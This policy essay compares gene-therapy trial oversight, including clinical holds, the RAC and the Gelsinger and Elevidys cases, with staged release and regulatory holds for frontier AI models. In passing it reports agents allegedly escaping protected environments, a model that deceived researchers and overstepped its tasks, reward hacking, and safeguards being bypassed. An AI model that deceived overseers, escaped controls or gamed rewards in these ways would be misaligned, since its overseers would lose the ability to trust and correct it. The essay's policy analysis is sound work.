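Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. This measure has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. But methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, and a fixed threshold gradually stops distinguishing the most dangerous models from the rest.

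Developers can easily count a model's users and raise the number in steps. Limiting the number of users should reduce how many people suffer harms that affect individual users, such as bad medical advice. It does little to prevent a catastrophe that one person with access to the model could cause.

Autonomy means how much a model can do before a person checks its work, and with what tools. An agent might start by reading files, then edit them in a closed environment, and only later get access to the internet or the company's own training systems. Autonomy has no unit of measurement, but developers control it directly and can withdraw a permission in minutes. Internal deployment is a poor match for a low first dose, because a model whose only users are a few thousand employees may have wider permissions than any customer would ever get. The agents that allegedly broke out of OpenAI's protected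 environments in July 2026 had no public users.

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The yardstick they suggested came from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and is called perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and notes the probability *p* that it gave to each piece that actually came next. Over *N* pieces, the perplexity is

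exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is attractive as a basis for a limit because it is a single number, takes little computation, and can be measured while a model is still in training.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. This can make it much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so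 a developer close to the limit would have a strong reason to do more of it. But models trained this way sometimes learn to get the reward without doing the work properly.

Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out using perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity could still be one of several triggers for closer testing, because a sharp improvement would be worth investigating regardless of what the developer did next.

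In the Capsida trial, the girl's dose looked low because everyone compared it with doses of older vectors. Her vector travelled to different parts of the body, so the comparison gave little idea of the danger. A cap on compute or perplexity could mislead in the same way once developers change how they train. Those measures describe how powerful a model is, while users and permissions determine how exposed people and computer systems are to it. A rule for staged release would have to track both power and exposure, and require testing to start over when the training method changes, even if the familiar numbers look safe.

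### Which parts carry over

Treating a few people first carries over well to AI, and for common harms AI developers can do it better than gene therapists. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show signs of possible suicidal intent. If a developer gave a new model to 10 million users picked at random, it would expect about 15,000 such users in a week. A 5% increase would add 750, and the difference from an equally large group on the old model would be much larger than chance would be likely to produce. Gene therapists, with three people in a group and no comparison group, could not detect such a small increase. The developer would still have to choose the right thing to count and check it before deciding on a wider release.

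Stopping rules carry over too, if the developer commits to a number beforehand. "We will pause if we see concerning behaviour" leaves the decision to people who want the launch to go ahead. In the example above, the developer might agree to stop the rollout if the new group had 3% more of these conversations than the old one, and name who checks the count. For internal agents, one confirmed attempt to get round a control could be enough, just as one Grade III reaction was supposed to be enough at Penn. The rule also has to cover other products built on the same model, of which there may be dozens. Capsida stopped two trials for unrelated diseases because they shared a viral shell.

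The safety margin is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be 10 times less capable than a dangerous one, and abilities can improve unevenly. Waiting periods are more useful, but their length should depend on the harm. A few days may be enough to reveal that an agent misuses its permissions, but emotional dependence can take months to develop, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Amodei has proposed a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would at least apply to the internal stage, where a wait would currently help most.

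A legislature could combine these by requiring a written plan before the first substantial internal use of a new frontier model. For each stage, the plan would list the permissions, the number of users, the waiting period, and the results that would stop the next stage from starting. This would slow research, and developers will object to that, but they could still run ordinary experiments in a closed environment without a plan, as biologists can work on cells in a dish before anyone approves a human trial.

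### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's parameters completes all the later stages of release at once, so the developer cannot start with a small group of users or use a stopping rule to halt the release. People can also remove the model's safeguards with further training, or connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested. The Capsida investigators could at least protect the second child, but a developer that has published a model can protect people only by holding back its next one.

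OpenAI found a partial way round this in 2019. It published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from the smallest in February to the largest in November, and looked for misuse between releases. Releasing a larger model at each stage was like raising the dose in a clinical trial. The method works only if other developers don't publish something stronger in the meantime, which is much harder to count on now than it was then.

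The better option is to publish last. A developer can first offer the model from its own computers for some months, watch what people do with it, let outside researchers strip away its safeguards under supervision, and publish only if the stripped version is acceptable. Publication lets independent researchers study the model and means its users do not depend on one company, and a ban would lose these large benefits. But the evidence needed before publication should be much stronger than for a model the developer can switch off. The test conversations would have to cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and a month without incident on the developer's own computers is weak evidence about those.

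## Stopping, penalising and restarting

Releasing a product in stages protects people only if somebody can prevent the next stage. In gene therapy, a sponsor can stop its own trial, as Capsida did, or the FDA can stop it with a clinical hold.

### How a clinical hold works

A sponsor has to notify the FDA before it first tries a new drug in people, and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. This objection is called a clinical hold, and it can also stop a trial that is already running. The FDA's power to impose holds comes from section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main American drug law. The FDA already had its own rules on holds when Congress added part of the procedure to that section in 1997 (Federal Register, 1998).

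The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for putting a trial on hold (an IND is an application to test an investigational new drug). The agency can hold a Phase I trial if the risk to participants is unreasonable and significant, if the investigators are unqualified, if the information they rely on is misleading, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. The last ground is especially useful because the FDA can act without first proving a danger. One of the agency's example reasons for a hold is a plan to dose everyone at once with a product that may cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, which was the mistake made in London in 2006.

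The director of the FDA division that reviews the product decides whether to impose a clinical hold, and FDA procedure does not let directors delegate that decision to anyone more junior. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, staff first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the FDA can impose the hold by telephone, and must send written reasons within 30 days. No new participants may then receive the drug, and those already taking it normally stop. Stopping treatment has little effect in gene therapy, because most participants have already had their only dose.

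To restart a halted trial, the sponsor must respond to every fault listed in the FDA's letter. The FDA then has 30 days to reply, but even if it misses that deadline, the trial stays closed until it gives permission. A new trial, by contrast, can begin if the FDA does not reply.

When the FDA was writing its rules, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the sponsor had used up its appeals, unless participants' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA answered that its reviewers have little time before a trial starts, and that a sponsor can change the trial's direction without advance notice once it has started. Immediate holds are hard on a sponsor who turns out to be right, but the delay is easier to repair than an injury to a participant.

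Under FDA guidance on misconduct, the agency may also put an investigator's other trials on hold, because formal penalties may come too late to protect the people in them. In James Wilson's case, for example, the FDA stopped all of his institute's trials four months after Jesse Gelsinger died, but its attempt to disqualify him was still undecided more than four years after it began.

### Three holds compared

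| | Penn, January 2000 | Retroviruses in blood stem cells, January 2003 | Regenxbio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every trial at one institute | 27 American trials of one technique | One company's treatments for two related diseases in January, and for one of them in August |
| Trigger | A death, then an inspection that found poor monitoring | A second French child with an illness like leukaemia | A child's brain tumour, then masses on five patients' spines |
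| Length | The institute gave up human trials after four months | About three months | The second hold began in August |
| Terms of restart | Correct the faults in oversight; the institute never restarted | Trial by trial, with new safeguards | Answer the FDA's safety concerns |

The FDA matched the scope of each hold to the fault. At Penn the fault was in how one institute ran its trials, so the agency did not halt research elsewhere at the university, which had more than 3,900 research projects involving people, according to Steinbrook. The university first tried to reopen the gene therapy programme but soon changed its mind. In May 2000 it limited the institute to laboratory and animal work, and the institute closed in the summer of 2002.

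In 2003 the fault lay in the vector, so being careful did not reduce an investigator's risk of causing leukaemia. After the first French child fell ill in 2002, the FDA stopped the three American trials that most resembled the French one, and after a second child fell ill it stopped 27 more. Its outside advisers met at the end of February 2003, and in April it began letting trials resume, although nobody had yet made the vector safe. For children with SCID-X1, the advisers recommended limiting the treatment to those for whom a transplant had failed or was not an option. The terms for restarting therefore depended on the patient's other treatment options as well as on the danger.

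The American company Regenxbio was testing RGX-121, an AAV treatment for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disease that often damages the brain. The January hold followed a brain tumour in a child who had received the company's treatment for a related disease, Hurler syndrome. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) reported that scans in August found masses on the spines of five people who had received RGX-121 three to six years before. The company called the masses "likely" benign and said that the five had no symptoms and were stable or improving on tests of thinking and behaviour. It may be right, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Halting testing again could not help those five people, but it kept others from receiving the treatment while doctors worked out what the masses were.

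### Elevidys, a treatment already on sale

A clinical hold applies to trials. Stopping a treatment that doctors already prescribe is harder, as the FDA found in July 2025 with Elevidys, the American company Sarepta's AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it, and Sarepta had stopped supplying it for patients like them. Then it emerged that a man in a Sarepta trial for another muscle disease had also died of liver failure after receiving a treatment that used the same viral shell.

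On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for that other disease on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying it had seen no new danger in boys who could still walk and would keep supplying them. The FDA can suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, but it had chosen to ask first. Three days later Sarepta agreed to pause shipments. It still needed the agency's approval for other products, which gave it a reason to comply.

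Some families objected to the pause. Duchenne destroys muscle that does not grow back, and they thought that parents and doctors should decide whether to take the risk. They were right that waiting could harm patients, but nobody could say how much, because the treatment's main trial had missed its primary goal. The FDA investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys had not caused it. On 28 July it recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. The next day Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the agency amid criticism from political commentators and some families, but he returned within two weeks.

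In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most prominent kind of warning, about liver failure. The restriction was sensible and close to what Sarepta had proposed in July, but reaching it took ten days of public dispute over a treatment that about a thousand people had received. A regulator that tried to withdraw a chatbot from hundreds of millions of people should expect far more resistance.

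### The penalties after Gelsinger's death

Gelsinger's family sued the investigators, the university and others in September 2000 and settled two months later for an undisclosed sum. The federal government also accused the investigators and their institutions, under a law against defrauding the government, of making false statements in grant applications and in reports to the FDA and the ethics committees. In February 2005 Penn agreed to pay $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where Mark Batshaw worked, agreed to pay $514,622. Both institutions also promised stronger ethics review, and none of the accused admitted wrongdoing.

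Wilson agreed that until February 2010 he would not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial or take part in human research without restrictions. He had done no such research since January 2000, so the limits on his clinical work lasted ten years. He kept his laboratory and continued developing vectors there. Batshaw and Steven Raper accepted lesser restrictions.

The fines were too small to deter an institution of Penn's size. Wilson's company, Genovo, had been giving his institute more than $4 million a year, so Penn's fine equalled less than seven weeks of that funding. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Penn's shares were worth about $1.4 million and Wilson's about $13.5 million, although the share price later fell steeply.

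A penalty deters someone who is weighing costs only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The investigators had broken their stopping rule more than a year before anyone died, and no inspector came until after the death. If they had put the chance of punishment at 1 in 50, a fine of $517,496 would have had an expected cost of about $10,000, and pausing the trial could easily have cost more.

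The other consequences were heavier. Wilson lost his institute and a decade of clinical work, which an ambitious researcher would fear more than a fine that the university pays. But the formal penalties came more than five years after the death, and the investigators could hardly have expected anything so severe for pausing the trial late. Frequent inspections with modest, quick penalties would probably have done more to make them obey the rule. Lawsuits can compensate a family, but a legal analysis that Steinbrook cites warns that they may push ethics committees towards box-ticking.

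### AI developers that stopped themselves

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. It cancelled the release in September because the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model had not followed instructions in tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

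OpenAI did stop, at some commercial cost, and the people who made the decision knew the model better than any inspector could. But OpenAI also set the standard, judged the result and decided when to continue. About seven weeks later it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Under a clinical hold, someone outside the company would have had to agree that the successor did not have the fault. Cancelling a release also does not prevent a company's own staff from using the model.

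On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors do not always punish caution.

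Such a delay gains less time if other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the company's other research goes on. The figure comes from the group's own model of AI progress and is very uncertain, but the reasoning is sound. A clinical hold stops the activity that exposes people to danger, while Anthropic delayed one training run and left its existing models in use.

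A voluntary stop also helps others only if they hear about it. After Gelsinger died, the NIH learned that another hospital's gene therapy trial had stopped in June 1999, after three of its first six patients, all terminally ill with cancer, died. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, stopped publicly. A law could require any developer that stops for safety reasons to tell a regulator why.

### The order of 12 June 2026

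The US government has already forced a developer to switch off two models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic took both models offline three days after releasing them.

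The Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the order was a misunderstanding and did not specify the security concern (AP, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

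The order was as quick as a clinical hold, and it worked on a product that had just gone on sale. But the government used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, and an American could misuse a model just as easily. Egan (2026), a former government lawyer, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. If Anthropic's account is right, the order also lacked a list of faults, which is the most useful part of a hold because a company cannot correct faults it has not been told about.

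*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two weeks later, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that this improvised oversight did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The executives have an interest in predictable rules, but so does the public, because an official who doesn't have to explain why they stopped a model can stop it for bad reasons.

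### Proposed powers and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the government be able to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a company may use a much more capable model to help improve later ones. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. In June, Anthropic had proposed fines that would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

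Other companies' proposals are weaker on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's June plan with one OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release. It also notes that most of what such a system needs does not yet exist.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish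 to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the solution.

Sacks has a good argument against making every AI business prepare a risk assessment, but a weaker one against letting a regulator stop a model, because a hold places no burden on companies that never receive one. A legislature could require the paperwork only for the most capable models and still let a regulator stop any model it has good reason to think is dangerous, including a small one. VandeHei and Allen say that small downloadable models can also be risky.

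A more practical difficulty, according to Lifland, is that tests of AI models are still so crude that officials and companies will argue over almost every decision to block one. His group supports the power to block models anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. The FDA responded to the same difficulty by making missing information a reason for a hold, and that rule would suit AI well. If a developer cannot show how its model behaves with a new set of permissions, a regulator could withhold those permissions without first proving that the model would abuse them.

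### What authorities can halt or fine now

| Law | Power to stop a model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | None comparable to a clinical hold | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None comparable to a clinical hold | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

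The Commission has been able to use these powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. They are the closest match to the FDA's, but they apply to models on the EU market, so they would be of little use against a dangerous training run in California. A US court could also issue an injunction, like the one campaign groups are seeking in California, but a judge would have to weigh technical evidence that an agency's staff could assess faster.

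The state fines repeat the mistake of 2005. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year earns $1 million in less than an hour, so a single fine of that size would not make it delay a profitable launch by even a day. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. An agency will rarely impose the maximum, but the company has to take the possibility seriously. Fines should rise with revenue and come with frequent checks, because even a large fine won't deter a company that expects to escape it.

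Fines also should not replace companies' liability to the people they harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly quotes Amodei's proposal to leave existing liability law intact and let states go further than a federal law in most areas. A careless company could still be sued even if it had followed the safety rules. Courts act slowly, as the families suing OpenAI have found, but they can award damages in proportion to the harm.

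### Restart conditions for AI

AI developers have a large advantage over Sarepta because they can restore an earlier model during a pause, whereas Sarepta had no earlier version of Elevidys to supply. When OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 that had made GPT-4o too flattering, users got the previous version back. A regulator could require developers to keep an earlier model ready to run, so that a hold would rarely leave customers without a model to use. This would fail only if the earlier model had the same fault.

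Regulators could also use partial holds for AI. The FDA can stop one part of a trial, and it eventually restricted Elevidys to one group of patients. An AI regulator could cut off a model's access to the internet, bar children from using it, or stop staff from using it to build its successor, while ordinary customers keep using it for tasks such as translating letters.

Restart criteria need more care, and developers should write them into the release plan before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, people will argue over what counts as fixed while the company loses money every day. If an agent gets round a control, the plan might require the developer to explain how it did so, show that the repaired model does not do it again in tests set by somebody else, and restart it with fewer permissions. The tests must be new, because a developer that retrains a model until it passes the test it failed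 may only have taught it to pass that test.

The FDA's deadlines are worth copying too, with one change for products in wide use. An emergency order could lapse after two weeks unless the regulator had given written reasons. If it had, the order would stay in force until the developer answered them. The regulator would have a fixed time to reply, and the developer could appeal to a court.

### Copies and rivals

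A hold cannot stop people from using copies of an open-weight model they already have, or thieves from using a model they have stolen. A regulator could still slow an open-weight model's spread by ordering the developer and the large hosting sites to stop offering the file. Even a model that never left the company may have written code or prepared training data for its successor before the hold. The hold would not remove that work, just as a hold on a trial does not remove the vector from Regenxbio's patients. The developer would have to trace and check the work before training continued.

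Competition at home is easier to deal with. If a regulator stops one company, its rivals gain customers and may still be using the same flawed method. The FDA avoided both problems in 2003 by stopping every American trial that used the technique. An AI regulator could do the same when a fault comes from a training method that several developers use.

It could not do so abroad. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He would pause research now and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. They disagree about stopping a whole industry for years, and no hold in gene therapy came close to that. A hold of a few weeks on one company's model would use up little of the American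 lead, but would do nothing about the same fault in a model trained abroad.

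## Independent review and financial conflicts of interest

People who decide whether a trial may start, or whether a halted one may resume, should not stand to gain from the decision. Gene therapy's overseers tried to ensure this in two ways, neither of which protected Jesse Gelsinger. Outside experts on the RAC questioned investigators in public, and universities limited what their researchers could own in the companies whose products they tested.

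### What the RAC could and could not see

By 1982, before gene therapy began, recombinant DNA had proved generally safe in laboratories and the RAC's work was winding down, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. That year a presidential ethics commission suggested that the RAC might review plans to put DNA into people, and the RAC agreed.

The RAC's first such review was slow. In 1988 Steven Rosenberg, a cancer surgeon at the NIH, wanted to give patients immune cells carrying a foreign gene so that his team could track the cells. The RAC's vote was split, but the NIH director wanted unanimity. Rosenberg recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that he thought this strange, since he could rarely get unanimity even within his own group. The team supplied more data, and in December the RAC approved the plan by 13 votes to 0 with one abstention.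 The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued over the review process, which delayed the first patient's treatment until May 1989.

Review by two federal bodies also caused confusion. In *The RAC Retires after a Job Well Done*, James Wilson recalls that he or his collaborators presented to the committee ten times, and that some of the presentations were "theatrical". He often found that the committee's public recommendations conflicted with the FDA's confidential ones. FDA staff attended, but they could not legally comment on what they had told him in private.

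This happened with the Penn trial. The RAC had won a change to the infusion route, but the FDA reversed it and nobody told the committee. The RAC's choice may not have been safer, though. If virus spilling out of the liver set off Gelsinger's reaction, infusing into a vein would have spread the virus around his body from the start.

The consent form also changed after it was reviewed. In the version that the RAC reviewed, the investigators told volunteers that monkeys had died. Penn's ethics committee approved the same wording and told the team not to alter it without permission. But the form that Gelsinger signed didn't mention the deaths. The legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson showed this in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010), using papers from the family's lawsuit. The reviewers had vetted the plans, but none of them went back to check that the investigators were running the trial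 as approved.

### After the RAC lost its vote

By 1995 the RAC had recommended 113 protocols for approval, and the NIH's advisers thought that case-by-case review mostly duplicated the FDA's work. After the RAC lost its vote on protocols in 1997, it still discussed about one in ten, but investigators could enrol patients as soon as the FDA and their two local committees had agreed. The RAC might therefore discuss a trial's dangers after the first patient had received the vector.

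In July 2000 an NIH working group considered giving the RAC back its vote. The group thought that losing the vote had probably made membership less attractive and led researchers to think that the committee's advice did not matter. But when the group pressed RAC members, they mainly wanted to discuss each novel trial before anyone enrolled in it.

Every trial under the NIH's rules already needed approval from a local biosafety committee. The group unanimously proposed that the committee withhold approval until the RAC had finished its review. The investigator would then have to respond publicly to the RAC's recommendations and explain why the team had rejected any of them. The NIH changed its guidelines that October so that the RAC's review came before enrolment.

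This was a good compromise. Investigators could still ignore the RAC, but they had to do so openly and before anyone was at risk. The compromise would also have helped with the Penn trial, because the group wanted investigators to report any changes the FDA had required.

### Winding the committee down

Researchers continued to complain about duplicated paperwork, and the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, whether the RAC still needed to review individual trials. Sharon Terry, a member of the institute's panel, said "We heard across the board" that RAC review was slowing down trials that should go ahead (Grens, *Ease Gene Therapy Reviews*). In December 2013 the panel advised the NIH to keep RAC review only for exceptional cases, such as trials with new vectors or particular safety worries. The panel also wanted the RAC to review other risky research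 in people (Check Hayden, 2013, *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review*).

The NIH narrowed the RAC's role in 2016. Local committees could then refer a trial to it if the trial carried an unknown risk, relied on animal tests of unknown value, or used a delivery method whose toxicity was poorly understood. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) reports that only about 1% of protocols went to the RAC under these rules. In April 2019 the NIH ended the RAC's review of individual trials. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and gave it broader subjects, such as gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population. In May 2025 NExTRAC's members learned that the government was closing the committee to improve efficiency. It met for the last time that September.

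The case for winding down the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was that the field had matured. By 2019 the FDA had licensed several gene therapies, and the NIH (2019) saw too little evidence to justify oversight that no other kind of clinical research received. James Wilson agreed, despite describing himself as "a loyal fan" of the RAC. As a vector developer, he stood to gain from faster approval, but he also named a drawback. The committee had made early safety data public, which the FDA cannot do and which helps everyone who uses a similar vector.

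Others objected that nothing would replace the RAC's public discussion. Some of the 43 people and organisations that commented on the NIH's plan said local committees lacked the expertise to judge these trials alone. The NIH answered that the committees could call in experts. But a local committee that calls in an expert does not hold a public meeting, and other hospitals may never hear what it learned.

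Cargill (2026), in *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, used transplants of animal organs into people as a test case for the new system. She found that ending national review had worrying implications for this and other new technologies. Finch and Gostin reply that NExTRAC's structure and limited resources meant it could never have covered every technology that met its criteria. They want a successor with enough money to deliberate continuously. Gostin's support for one carries some weight because he had chaired the Institute of Medicine panel that wanted a smaller role for the RAC.

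Narrowing the RAC's reviews in 2016 was easier to defend than abolishing the committee in 2019. If the RAC was reviewing only 1% of trials, its meetings can't have been delaying the rest. Duplicate registrations and safety reports were still a burden, but the NIH could have eliminated them by sharing one set of forms with the FDA.

The RAC might still have discussed the Capsida trial, for example, and someone at a public meeting might have asked Eid's question about the protein the vector attached to. The answer might not have saved the girl who died, but an hour of questions would have been a small burden.

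For AI, this suggests ending special review for familiar kinds of product and keeping it for new ones. Setting the end date in advance would be a poor way to do this, because AI developers can change their training methods in months and may soon replace a familiar type of model with one that reviewers don't know well.

### A new office for research ethics

Until 2000, the office that enforced federal rules on human research was part of the NIH, which also paid for much of that research. That year the government replaced the office with the Office for Human Research Protections, in the NIH's parent department. The new office had more standing, according to Steinbrook, and did not answer to the NIH. But the department was responsible for both the new office and the NIH, so they were not fully separate.

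The office could not review every trial itself and still relied on each institution's IRB. Federal inspectors had criticised these committees for reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. Penn increased its IRB support staff from 5 to 23 between 1998 and 2005. A larger staff can read more protocols but still works for a university that wants research money. As of 2007, Congress had not passed a law to make the system more effective.

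### Genovo

James Wilson helped found Genovo in 1992, while at the University of Michigan. The company had the right to market his discoveries in gene transfer. Penn recruited him a year later, when it wanted to earn more from its professors' work. "Now we're in the game and we're looking for some home runs," the manager of Penn's technology transfer office said in 1998.

By 1999 Genovo's payments made up a large part of the budget of Wilson's institute. Wilson and his family held 30% of the company, and Penn held 3.2%. Genovo and the NIH were the main funders of the trial in which Gelsinger died.

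Wilson says he made much less from his Genovo shares than the $13.5 million reported when another company bought Genovo. Robin Fretwell Wilson found that Penn's own papers implied the shares were worth $28.5 million to $33 million when the university approved the deal. The later fall in value matters little here, because Penn's officials had the earlier valuation when they decided how much his interest might influence him.

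Penn's conflict of interest committee took up the case in early 1995. According to the minutes of its February meeting, members asked how Wilson could assure the university that he would not be "conflicted" when making decisions that might affect Genovo. In the draft minutes, someone also asked how he and Penn could avoid liability "if a patient died", but that question was left out of the final version.

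The committee allowed the conflict to continue under conditions. Wilson could keep his shares, but they would carry no vote, and he could not sit on Genovo's scientific advisory board. Penn also made him give up the inventor's share of equity and royalties that he would normally have received. These conditions limited his control of the company, but the danger to volunteers came from his control of the trial, where he was still sponsor and co-investigator. Faculty members had suggested separating him from crucial decisions about the trial. Penn later stressed that Wilson had not recruited or treated patients, but the FDA found that he had attended the meetings where the team discussed prospective volunteers and changes to the protocol.

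Even Arthur Caplan, who gave the ethical advice, worked in Wilson's department. An outside panel that reviewed the institute in 2000 thought this arrangement did not allow independent advice. An ethicist from elsewhere could have made the same case for enrolling adults without raising doubts about independence.

### Whether the money mattered

James Wilson has denied that money influenced any clinical decision, and Steinbrook found no evidence that money had anything to do with the death. But in Bioethics Today, Paul Gelsinger blamed the conflicts of interest for a "blindness on the part of all parties to the dangers they were seeing", though he added that these were not bad men.

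Both could be right, since a person can discount a warning without thinking about money. Wilson held shares, had his reputation at stake and believed in the treatment, and any of these could have made a liver reaction in the fourth dose group look like a minor obstacle. Nobody can separate these motives afterwards, which is a reason to set rules in advance, but it also means that selling the shares might have made no difference.

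Robin Fretwell Wilson argued that stricter limits on what James Wilson owned would not have saved Gelsinger, and that a large stake should instead trigger continuous monitoring of the trial. Her argument is persuasive because the evidence of trouble was in the institute's own files, and FDA inspectors found it in less than two months once they looked. An outside monitor could have found the altered consent form and the misgraded liver reactions in time to act on them.

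### The rules that followed

Most of the new rules dealt with ownership.

| Year | Who set the rule | What it covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | American Society of Gene Therapy | People who choose, inform or treat volunteers should not own shares in the trial's sponsor | Professional standard |
| 2001–2002 | Association of American Medical Colleges | The interests of investigators, then those of institutions | Voluntary |
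| 2003 | Penn | Investigators may not hold any shares in a private sponsor, or more than $10,000 or 5% of a public one, until a year after the trial | Binding on faculty, with exceptions |
| 2004 | US health department | Questions that institutions and IRBs should ask about money | Advice |
| 2011 | US health department | Institutions must review interests above $5,000, down from $10,000, and tell the funder how they are managing any conflict | Binding on those with its research grants |

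The 2011 rule closed a gap in what institutions had to report. In 2000 they told the NIH only that they had found a conflict and resolved it, and the NIH had to ask for any details. Penn's rule would have stopped Wilson from working on the trial while he held his shares, unless the university found "compelling circumstances". A university might well find them for a star researcher who knows his vector better than anyone else. Penn's rule also covered only faculty members, so it did not address any shares Penn itself held.

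There is little evidence that any of these rules made volunteers safer. Steinbrook thought there was no way to know. A useful study would compare how often teams broke their protocols before and after their universities banned such shareholdings, but it would need inspection records from many hospitals. Surveys have mostly tested disclosure instead. In one that Robin Fretwell Wilson cites, people with asthma or diabetes read about researchers' financial interests, and some trusted the researchers less while others trusted them more.

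Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would eliminate financial conflicts as far as possible, because patients should not have to wonder about an investigator's motives. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, objected in 2008 that researchers have many other biases and that critics of industry had focused only on money. Ambition can distort judgment as much as owning shares can, but it makes sense to start with money because a university can ask a researcher to sell shares more easily than it can address ambition.

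### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

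| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, using company laptops and internal tools | What falls within the scope agreed with each |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Confidential information |
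| Whether it can hold up a report | It has given up any veto | It can ask for a delay |

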